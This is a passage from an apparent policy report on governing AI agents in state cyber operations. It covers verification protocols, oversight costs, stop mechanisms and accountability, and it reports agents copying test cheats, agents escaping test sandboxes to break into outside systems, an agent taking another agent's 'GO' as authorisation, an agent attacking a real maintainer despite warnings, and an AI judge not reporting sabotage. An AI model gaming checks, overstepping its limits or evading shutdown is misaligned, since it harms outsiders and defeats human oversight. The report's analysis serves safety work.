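Allies that exchange many warnings may want a shared system with rules about who can join. Each member then depends on the system's operator to apply those rules fairly. Kroehl proposes the Combined Evidence Protocol, which is meant to let members check that the operator does so, without having to trust it or appoint a new referee. The protocol gives a yes or no result on whether a rule has broad enough support from separate organisations to count as a shared convention, but it does not block anyone.

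The inputs are a list of the participating organisations, with their trust scores, voting weights, endorsements of one another and any vetoes. The operator publishes the list in permanent storage and records its fingerprint on public blockchains, so that it can't quietly change the list later. The thresholds are fixed beforehand. Anyone repeating the calculation then does the following:

1. Download the list and confirm that it matches the fingerprint.
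2. Remove organisations that are inactive, have too low a trust score, or look like Sybils.
3. Sort the rest into clusters. Two organisations belong together if their endorsements overlap by more than a set amount, whatever they call themselves.
4. Test five conditions, all of which must hold.

The overlap between organisations A and B is the number of endorsement partners they share, divided by the number that either of them has:

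*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

If they have ten partners between them and share nine, *J* is 0.9. That is above the threshold of 0.8, so they count as one cluster.

| Condition | Demonstration | Planned real use |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period, with no valid veto | 31 days | 31 days |
| Minimum number of organisations | 11 | 101 |
| Minimum number of clusters | 3 | 4 |
| Largest share of the votes for one organisation | 10% | 10% |
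| Largest share for one cluster | 34% or slightly more | 33% |

Twelve agencies with equal votes, in three clusters of four, would pass the demonstration test after 31 days without a veto, because each agency has 8.3 percent of the votes and each cluster has 33.3 percent. If two of the clusters began endorsing the same partners, they would merge into one cluster with 66.7 percent of the votes, leaving only two clusters, and the group would fail the test. An attacker who creates fake members would have to get them past the Sybil filter, spread them over several clusters and keep every share of the votes low, while the other members have a month to object.

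These thresholds don't suit states. In an alliance of five equal members, each has 20 percent of the votes, twice the limit. No alliance of governments is likely to include 101 cyber agencies. Close allies also tend to endorse the same partners, so the calculation would merge them. That is arguably correct, since close allies are not very independent of each other, but it means an alliance would have to choose its own thresholds.

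Kroehl argues that the design removes the need to trust whoever does the measuring, because anyone can repeat the calculation. But repeating it checks only the arithmetic. If the operator left an agency off the list, or gave it an unfairly low trust score, everyone who repeated the calculation would get the same wrong answer. Not everyone can repeat it yet, either. In the first phase, only parties that have signed data-processing agreements can see the data, and the cryptographic method that would let others verify the result without seeing the data has not been built.

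The evaluation is limited. The calculation runs from start to finish on a test network, but the registry it uses holds only dozens of agents, and Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested the Sybil filter against serious attackers. The register of participating organisations and the recording on several blockchains don't exist yet. The modest but useful idea for states is to publish the admission rules and the data in a form that lets every member repeat the calculation.

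### Cheating that spreads between agents

Each of the grounds for trust treats an agent as something to assess by itself. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gives a strong reason to doubt that this is enough. Reward hacking is the kind of cheating described above, in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round.)

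Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing code aimed at a particular test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In teams that started with no cheat to copy, a third of agents still cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

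Rejecting the cheat made agents less likely to copy it, but many still did. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68 percent still did so when the record added that auditors had later overturned the decision. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. This may be partly because the record shows a method that works, however it is labelled. Warnings from honest agents were much more effective if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied the cheat if it had no label, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted it.

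Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and no work was marked as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments in which Vaid controlled what the record contained, because agents with cheating neighbours were not a random group. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings.

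The results apply to allied agents that share a record of finished work. Suppose two states divide the 40 ransomware servers between them, and every agent must search for third-party data before a shutdown. One agent skips the search and enters "none found", and the shared log accepts the entry because the field is filled in. The other state's agents now see that this works. Vaid's findings suggest that some of them may do the same, even if they behaved perfectly when their own government tested them alone. The allies should therefore test their agents together. The log should also accept a search only after a check hidden from the agents, such as planting a sample medical file to see whether they report it.

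The study doesn't show that 94 percent of state agents would cheat. The faulty test could not be passed honestly, whereas an agent can usually search a server properly. All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, supplied about 80 percent of the agents. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

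Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The results are not a reliable ranking of companies, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. But the differences suggest that an alliance whose members use different models may be less exposed than one whose members all use the same one.

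### Central and decentralised trust among states

A central authority would decide which agents qualify and keep one list of them. This arrangement would be simple and fast, and the authority would be easy to hold responsible for mistakes. Huang and colleagues list its weaknesses as a single point of failure, limited capacity, secrecy about how it makes decisions, and its need to see private data. A worse problem for states is that the government of the country where the authority is located could pressure it. After the United States cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, an ally might well ask whether its agents would keep their standing in a dispute with Washington.

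The Belfer Center's June 2025 policy brief *The Rise of Agentic AI* warned that private companies or adversarial states would set the default rules unless the US government acted quickly. A2A still has no standard registry, so that default has yet to be set.

Decentralised designs spread the decision over many parties. Huang and colleagues propose a framework in which auditors put down a deposit and vote, losing part of the deposit if they vote dishonestly. They claim that its verdicts stay correct even if 30 percent of participants are hostile, and prove that honest auditors profit while malicious ones lose money. In an alliance of ten states with equal votes, three members acting together would make up that 30 percent. The proof about profit is also less reassuring when the auditors are governments, because an intelligence service might willingly lose its deposit to get a false verdict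 accepted. Open registration is even worse, as the fake reviewers on ERC-8004 show.

The best arrangement for close allies is probably for each state to vouch for its own agents and decide, task by task, which partners' vouching to accept, while all of them keep identical copies of a log of warnings, acceptances and corrections. No host government could then switch the system off, and a member that vouched for a bad agent couldn't later erase the record. This takes more effort than a central list because each pair of states has to negotiate, and ten states make 45 pairs.

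States that are only partly allied could use the same arrangement for fewer tasks. A government might accept a partner's warnings about criminal malware but not its claims about who was behind an attack, because the partner may have political reasons to mislead it about that. Shared logs would also have to cover less, because a list of warnings reveals what each side can detect.

Rivals gain little from each other's vouching, test results or track records, since each would expect the other to fake them. They can still exchange things that the recipient can check alone. For example, a malware sample is just as informative when it comes from an enemy, provided the recipient opens it on an isolated machine and disregards the message that came with it.

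## Human oversight and the power to stop an operation

Even when allies vouch carefully for their agents, each state must still notice when one of its own goes wrong and stop it. *Oversight* of an agent is the ability to know what it is doing, judge it in time, and change or stop it. A supervisor needs all three. An officer can't judge an agent's actions from a live record without time to read it, and one who sees that an agent has entered the wrong server can't intervene without a way to reach the agent.

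The meaning of "in time" depends on the action. In the ransomware case, an officer can review a list of file names the next morning, but she has to catch a wrongful shutdown before it starts. A gateway that checks each action beforehand leaves her fewer mistakes to catch, and an inquiry can assign blame afterwards. Oversight is what people can do between those checks and the inquiry, while the agents are running.

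### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons made "meaningful human control" a popular demand in the 2010s without settling what it meant. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). On their account, people control a system if it meets two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
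- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

They adapted these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. Neither condition requires a human to approve each step, so an agent can be under control while no one is monitoring it. If an officer approves every action without understanding it, the agent can still be out of control.

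A script that shuts down the clinic's server fails the tracking condition because no fact about patients would change what it does. An agent that stops when it finds patient records responds to the reason that matters most here, but it might still fail the tracing condition. It would fail if neither the officer who signed the order and launched it nor anyone above her could have known that it could choose its own route through other people's machines, because nobody would have understood what the order set in motion.

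The account is harder to apply when human reasons conflict. The officer wants 40 servers off within 72 hours, and the minister wants no patient to suffer. An agent can't satisfy both at the clinic's server, so the mandate has to specify which reason takes priority. The two conditions also don't require that anyone be able to stop the system. An agent that tracked reasons perfectly would hardly need a stop button, but nobody can establish beforehand that an agent will do so in a network it has never seen, so the power to stop it is a safeguard in case it doesn't.

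### The cost of reviewing 20,000 actions

Suppose again that the 50 agents take 20,000 actions in 72 hours, and that a person spends two minutes reviewing each one:

*20,000 × 2 minutes = 40,000 minutes ≈ 667 hours*

Finishing the review within the operation would require nine or ten people working at all times, or about 28 people on eight-hour shifts. The number of actions is realistic. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents in a real break-in took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend and the victim later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

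Reviewing only 5 percent of the actions, or 1,000, would take about 33 hours. One person at a time could do that with more than half of the 72 hours to spare. What the state gives up depends on how it picks the 1,000. If it picks them at random, the chance of seeing a problem depends on how often the problem occurs:

| Wrongful actions among the 20,000 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
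|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | about 64% |
| 200 | over 99.9% |

Random review is good at finding repeated mistakes but can easily miss a single one, such as the one involving the clinic's server. The state should therefore review all 40 shutdowns and use the other 960 reviews for other actions. Some of those actions should still be chosen at random, because a reviewer who looks only at actions that planners considered risky will never find a risk the planners overlooked. Reviewers should also sometimes follow one agent's work from start to finish. In the 2025 espionage campaign, each small task looked legitimate by itself, so a reviewer who saw only isolated actions might have approved them all.

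Selection can also fail because the records searched are incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding any further case as serious. At two minutes each, one person working around the clock would need about 35 years to review the flagged transcripts alone. A model has to do most of the reviewing at that scale, although it may share blind spots with the model it is checking.

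Human reviewers have a different weakness: approving by habit. If the first 300 requests are fine, an officer may start giving each one ten seconds instead of two minutes. At that pace she would get through 1,000 requests in under three hours, and the log would contain the same 1,000 approvals as if she had studied every one. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A state could mix known bad requests with real ones and measure how many the reviewer catches, as long as software blocks any test request she approves.

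### The West Point agenda on trust

How closely a reviewer checks an agent's work depends partly on how much she trusts the agent. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, treats trust as a central problem. It describes a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to govern them. It argues that the parts of this deficit reinforce each other: operators distrust agents they can't understand, distrust delays deployment, and officials write poor rules because they lack experience of deployment.

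The agenda comes from three months of weekly discussions among the researchers, not from a new experiment, but it draws on earlier studies of people working with AI. Some of the findings would affect how an agent should report to the officer in the ransomware case:

- An explanation increases an operator's trust only if she sees it as relevant to her own decisions. It works best when the agent also states how confident it is.
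- Too much explanation overloads her.
- Explanations should come through the channels her team already uses, or she is likely to miss or ignore them.
- After a mistake by an agent, the methods people use to regain each other's trust work much less well.

Dotterrer and colleagues leave open how often a human should check an agent. Checking every action destroys the advantage of speed, and checking too rarely lets errors build up unnoticed. They suggest that agents flag decisions about which they have low confidence. That would help when an agent's confidence is low, but in 2025 Claude reported invented findings as if they were real, so an officer can't review only the flagged decisions.

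A more doubtful recommendation is that an agent should use tested "trust-repair strategies" to win back its operators' confidence after a mistake. Trust that has fallen after a mistake should stay low until somebody has found and fixed the cause. An agent skilled at reassuring people would encourage them to approve its actions out of habit, which would undermine selective review. Too little trust can also do harm, since an operator who ignores a correct warning may let an intruder in. Operators' trust should match the agent's reliability.

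The agenda's account of what agents can do is out of date. It describes them as unable to sustain long operations, citing a model that never succeeded on one benchmark, and therefore expects humans to direct the work and make up for the agents' weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into the Zero Energy network on every attempt, which makes that reason for keeping humans involved much weaker. States will increasingly have to choose to keep them involved, even when this slows an operation down.

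### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during internal tests of the models' hacking skills. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran with reduced safeguards, on machines that were supposed to have no internet access. Many of the 898 tasks were close to impossible, and 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

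Agents that were meant to work separately got onto the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other people's systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and some of the company's credentials. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also accessed an account on another, unnamed service. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The effort was pointless because most of the agents already had the answer they needed and were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grader didn't make.

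People had several warnings before the break-in. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and, according to Axios, the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the security team's repairs wiped the message board. The people in charge did not yet understand what the board was, and testing resumed. OpenAI detected the wider intrusion on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

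Of the three abilities, OpenAI had the power to stop the test at any point. It had part of the necessary knowledge but judged it badly. It also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, since the company has refined its monitoring with hindsight.

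For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the rate seen in the ransomware case, agents would take about 139 actions in that time. The rule is an improvement because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, but it helps less when they are confident and mistaken, as the staff on call in June may have been.

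In one exchange on the message board, an agent hesitated because its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. This is particularly relevant to states because an order to wait for approval is useless if an agent accepts approval from anyone who offers it. Some other agents read the board and refused to take part.

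### Mythos 5 attacks a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *Incident Report* describes a second case from the same month. Institute staff ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. They deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the suppliers' cyber safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

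In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The investigation found no real-world harm, but UK AISI acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) also credits platform defences and the agents running out of their token allowance, which limits how much text a model may process in a run.

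The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then ended every run within about an hour. The power to stop worked well once staff used it, but by then the behaviour had gone on for roughly three days, as long as the whole ransomware operation.

During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the case in a simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked the model separately, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. But it kept attacking just as often, and with 16 edits it attacked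 in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This is close to a direct test of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, and Mythos 5 failed it. The model could state the reason to stop when asked, but the reason did not change what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", because its arguments about the maintainer were clearly invalid and all favoured continuing. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it by making the attack look acceptable, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's confidence in that kind of monitoring.

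The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Supplier | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
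| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | none |

The low figures for the newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that they were being tested. The figure for GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem, because the model stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

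### What follows for agents ordered to attack

The agents in both incidents had been ordered to attack a target, as a state's agents would be, and they attacked others when the permitted target proved too difficult. A state should therefore expect that an agent permitted to attack one system may attack others, especially when the task is hard and the agent has no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. A mandate could likewise state that "unable to enter server 12" is an acceptable result.

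A state's agent would have no reason to believe its targets were simulated, so that excuse should be rarer. But it could use other excuses. For example, it could rationalize entering a 41st server by concluding that the server obviously belonged to the same group.

The incidents are little evidence of how often this would happen in a real operation. The UK testers had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem to the agent that no permitted solution existed. A competent mandate would avoid both mistakes. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public product cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The missing safeguards are a weaker reason to discount the results, because a state that wants to attack would probably remove many of them too.

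The incidents also don't show agents defying a shutdown, since the runs stopped when staff ended them. But the staff owned the machines, and a state whose agent is running inside someone else's network doesn't have that advantage. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. A state can meet that requirement in a laboratory, but only to a limited extent on an adversary's network.

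### A stop order that only the operator can give

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that forecast fully autonomous attacks for 2028 to 2030, identifies a conflict in the design of such agents. An agent in a hostile network must resist defenders' attempts to shut it down, deceive it or take it over, but it must also stop as soon as its own operator orders it to. The institute suggests fail-safes including a shutdown mechanism that only the deploying state can use, and self-deletion when the agent starts behaving abnormally. But a defender who discovered such a mechanism might be able to stop every copy of the agent. Making the agent harder for defenders to stop may also make it harder for its operator to stop.

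A digital signature resolves part of the conflict, because the agent can ignore any stop order that lacks one. Defenders can still block a genuine order, however, and a signing key can leak. A model trained to expect enemy deception could also use the possibility of forgery as a pretext for ignoring a genuine order. After Mythos 5, it would be unwise to assume that a model won't do this. Simple software outside the model should check the signature and, if it is valid, cut the model off without relying on the model's judgment.

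The state also has to decide which mistake it would rather risk. If an agent obeys a forged stop order, the state loses time or perhaps the operation. If the agent ignores a genuine one, a clinic may lose its records. Escalators are a sensible precedent, since anyone can stop one in an emergency but only staff can restart it. A state could similarly let any officer on duty stop the agents with one key, and require two senior officers to restart them. This suits an operation against criminals, where a false stop does little harm. In a war, a false stop might expose soldiers to attack, and commanders would reasonably want stricter requirements for stopping the agents.

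### Commands, expiry and silence

A stop command needs a working connection at the moment someone wants to use it. Two alternatives reverse this, so that the agent needs a connection to continue:

| Method | If the connection fails | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | The agent carries on | Defenders block the command, or forge it with a leaked key |
| Expiring permission | The agent stops when its permission runs out | The agent no longer needs the permission |
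| Automatic halt on lost contact | The agent stops after a set period of silence | Anyone who can cut the connection can stop the agent |

The state has to choose how long each expiring permission lasts. The 50 agents take about 278 actions an hour in total. If an officer decides to stop them but can't reach them, a ten-minute permission lets them take up to 46 more actions, and a one-hour permission up to 278. Shorter permissions are safer but make the operation more fragile, because with ten-minute permissions, a ten-minute network fault would halt everything.

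Expiry works only if something checks the permission. An agent running on the target's machines with an administrator's password it obtained there can act without needing anything from the state. Expiry then has to cut off the model itself, for example by ending its access to the computers it runs on.

An automatic halt on lost contact stops the agent when nobody knows what it is doing. It also lets defenders stop the agent easily by disconnecting the machine. This drawback is limited, because a defender who has found the right machine has usually ended the agent's work there anyway.

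None of these methods is much use for an agent like the one the US Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE, which would work in a network with no outside connection. A command can't reach it, nobody can renew its permissions, and a rule to halt when it loses contact would stop it at once. The state can only set limits in advance, such as a fixed number of hours or actions. The token allowance that cut short some of Mythos 5's runs acted as such a limit, though nobody had intended it as a safety measure.

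For the ransomware operation, it makes sense to combine several ways of stopping the agents. If they run on the state's own machines, an officer can send a stop command, with permissions that expire every ten minutes as a backup if the command fails. As a last resort, she can switch off the machines. Even this does not stop the effects the agents have already caused. When OpenAI halted its tests, some of its agents had already copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

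### When stopping does more harm than finishing

An agent that stops halfway through copying a file usually does no damage, but some other steps are dangerous to interrupt:

- *Changing data.* If an agent stops while altering a database, it may leave the records in a state that neither the owner nor the attacker can use.
- *Moving a service.* A defensive agent may be transferring a hospital's systems from infected servers to clean ones. If it stops in the middle, neither set may work.
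- *Leaving a way in.* An agent that has weakened a system's defences in order to enter, and then stops dead, leaves the opening for other criminals.

Software engineers handle a version of this problem in databases by grouping related changes into a *transaction*, which either completes fully or leaves the data as it was. Planners of a cyber operation can do something similar by dividing the work into steps with a safe stopping point after each. Officers could then choose among three orders: freeze immediately, finish the current step and then stop, or withdraw and repair any openings. On the clinic's server, an officer who learns of the patient records during the copying should order a freeze. But if the server has already begun shutting down, letting it finish may protect the records better than interrupting it while it is still saving them.

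Expiring permissions need the same care. An agent with four minutes left on its permission should not begin a step that takes six.

Letting an agent finish a step after a stop order also carries a risk, because an agent trying to complete its task might argue that stopping would be more dangerous. Before the operation begins, officials should therefore list the steps an agent may finish and set a maximum time for each, and software outside the model should enforce both. If an orderly shutdown normally takes 90 seconds, the agent might get two minutes after a stop order. Any extra time should require approval from the officer, who may know something about the server that the agent does not.

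## Accountability inside the state when an agent exceeds its mandate

In another version of the clinic case, the mandate forbids shutting down any server that shows signs of a third party's data, and nobody stops the agent in time. The agent opens the patient records on the clinic's server, mistakes them for made-up test data, and reports that it found nothing belonging to outsiders. The gateway relies on that report. An operator with a queue of other requests approves the shutdown after nine seconds, and the clinic has to cancel a week of treatment. Asking who is responsible could then mean four different things.

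### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

A party *causes* a harm if the harm would not have happened without its actions. It is *to blame* if it acted wrongly and has no good excuse. It is *liable* if the law requires it to pay for the damage. It is *accountable* if it has a duty to explain and answer for its conduct to a body that can impose consequences.

Suppose a delivery driver hits a parked car because a mechanic fitted the van's brakes badly. The driver caused the damage, the mechanic is to blame, the garage is liable, and the garage's manager has to explain the mistake to the authority that licenses it. In the clinic's case, the answers look like this:

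| Party | Cause? | To blame? | Liable to pay? | Accountable to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving official | Yes: she signed a list that included the server | If she ignored a warning or never asked what else the servers held | Rarely in person | Her minister or president, and the legislature |
| Commander | Yes: he set the pace and staffing of the reviews | If he knew that operators were approving requests at a glance | Rarely in person | His superiors and, in a serious case, a court martial |
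| Operator | Yes: she approved the shutdown | Partly, though she had a false report and little time | Rarely in person | Her commander |
| Contractor that built the gateway | Yes: the gateway trusted the agent's own report | If it knew that this needed a separate check | To the state, under its contract | The agency that hired it |
| Model supplier | Yes: it trained the model | If it hid a known fault | Little, if its contract limits liability | Its customer, and any regulator with power over military models |
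| Agent | Yes, most directly | No | No, since it owns nothing | Nobody, since it has nothing to lose |

All six are causes, so proving causation does little to show who is to blame. The operator is the most likely to get more blame than she deserves, because her name is on the last approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. If the commander gave the operator more requests than anyone could read, he probably deserves more blame than she does.

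### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may deserve blame in cases like this. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and users of learning machines cannot predict what the machines will do, so it is unfair to hold them responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Applied to AI agents, it goes as follows:

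1. A person deserves blame for an act only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. When an agent chooses its own steps, nobody controls or can foresee the particular act that goes wrong.
3. The agent cannot deserve blame either. Sparrow's reason is that punishment makes no sense for a machine that cannot suffer.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the act.

Sparrow adds that a state may kill in war only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for an officer to control but are not fully responsible for what they do. Shutting down a server rarely kills anyone, so his conclusion about weapons applies less directly here, but the four steps still apply to the clinic.

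The second premise is the easiest to attack, because people can often foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing the particular one. Negligence law already makes this distinction. In a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1963, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in and was burned in an explosion that nobody could have predicted. The judges still found the workmen's employer liable, because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable.

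This reply mostly succeeds. Since the summer of 2026, when agents in tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked outsiders, no commander can plausibly claim to be surprised that an agent went beyond its targets. Mistaking real records for test data is also a predictable error. However, the reply blames people for how they deployed the agent, not for the shutdown itself. If the officials had tested the agent well, added a second check and still had bad luck, they might deserve no blame at all, which would leave the same gap as in medicine when a careful surgeon loses a patient.

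A second reply is that command responsibility counts against the first premise, that blame requires control over the act itself. Under this doctrine, a commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them, even if he did not order the crimes. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1946 for failing to control troops who had committed atrocities in the Philippines.

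This reply largely fails as law. The doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and an agent cannot commit one. Most wrongful cyber operations would not be war crimes anyway. Distance can also help a commander's defence. In 2018 the International Criminal Court acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba on appeal, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country. An officer whose agents are inside a foreign network could make a similar argument. These objections are weaker against the moral idea behind the doctrine, that someone with the power to supervise can deserve blame for not using it. A military could apply that idea through its ordinary rules on neglect of duty.

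The third reply is that someone can be responsible even when nobody deserves blame. A state can decide in advance which office must answer for an operation, whoever turns out to be at fault. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, although an official inquiry later found that the government was not to blame for the invasion. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens similarly proposed that a senior person accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did, in return for the status of the post.

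This reply doesn't answer the argument about blame, because agreeing to take a punishment is not the same as deserving it. But it does provide accountability, which is probably what the clinic needs more. An office-holder can explain what happened, pay from a budget and change the rules. The arrangement works only if the post carries real power over the operation. Otherwise the state has appointed a "moral crumple zone" in advance, a person who will take the blame for something they had little control over.

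### Governing agents as infrastructure

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) focuses more on what restrains an agent before a failure than on who deserves blame afterwards. An operator tempted to skip a check knows that doing so could end her career, and this affects her choice. An agent has no career, so the consequences of its shortcuts fall on the people around it, usually afterwards. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

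The mismatch remains even if agents get better at prediction. An agent might correctly predict that a shutdown will hurt a clinic and still go ahead because it is rewarded for completing its task. Developers could perhaps train agents to value their own survival, so that penalties would deter them. But DeBardeleben points out that such an agent would also have a reason to hide its defects and resist being switched off.

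DeBardeleben concludes that organisations should often govern agents with real powers as they govern critical infrastructure, not as moral actors. They should keep permissions narrow, try risky changes in a test area, make actions reversible where possible and keep good records. Above all, the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. In DeBardeleben's main example, an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation might loosen an error check so that the run finishes, hiding the fault that the scientists need to see. A separate reviewer should therefore examine the change and the evidence for it, and an auditor should later look for a pattern of weakened checks across many decisions.

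This separation was missing in the case of the clinic's server, where the agent assigned to shut the server down also certified that it was safe to do so. An agent with no part in the shutdown should have searched the files, preferably one running on a different model. DeBardeleben cites an Anthropic simulation in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

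Critics can say that this is ordinary safety engineering, and that liability already gives an organisation a reason to be careful. DeBardeleben grants much of this, but replies that liability has no effect at the moment of action unless the organisation has already turned it into controls. The reply is convincing, although DeBardeleben offers no experiment to show how much separating the roles would help. Officials also cannot use the comparison with infrastructure to call the shutdown a "system failure" and avoid further questions. After a bridge collapses, investigators still ask who approved the design, and DeBardeleben likewise leaves responsibility with whoever deployed the agent.

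### What a log must contain

An inquiry into the shutdown can assign blame only if it can reconstruct the decision. The log would need to include:

- the mandate and the gateway's rules at that moment, with their version numbers;
- which copy of the agent acted, which model it ran on, and the instructions and messages it had received;
- the files it opened and the text that actually reached the model, since software may cut off a long file before the first diagnosis;
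- every command, with its time and result, including commands that the gateway refused;
- every approval, with the approver's name, what her screen showed and how long she looked at it;
- every alert, and who dismissed it.

If the operator's screen showed only "no third-party data found", she had little chance of catching the mistake. If it also listed a folder named "patients", her nine-second review is much harder to defend. The log must keep the model's original output, because the model may respond differently when investigators run it again.

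Investigators also have to know that nobody has edited the log. One common method gives each entry a cryptographic fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

*fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

Each log entry can carry a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing entry 500 then changes its fingerprint and every later one. The unit that ran the operation could still rewrite the whole log and recalculate all the fingerprints, so an outside body, such as an inspector's office, should receive the latest fingerprint every hour to check against the log. This protects only what the unit recorded and can't reveal actions it left out.

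This log would contain patients' diagnoses, so the state should seal those parts and let only investigators open them. A log this detailed may be impossible to get from an ECHOTRIBBLE agent, which is meant to report as little as possible and remove itself when it finishes.

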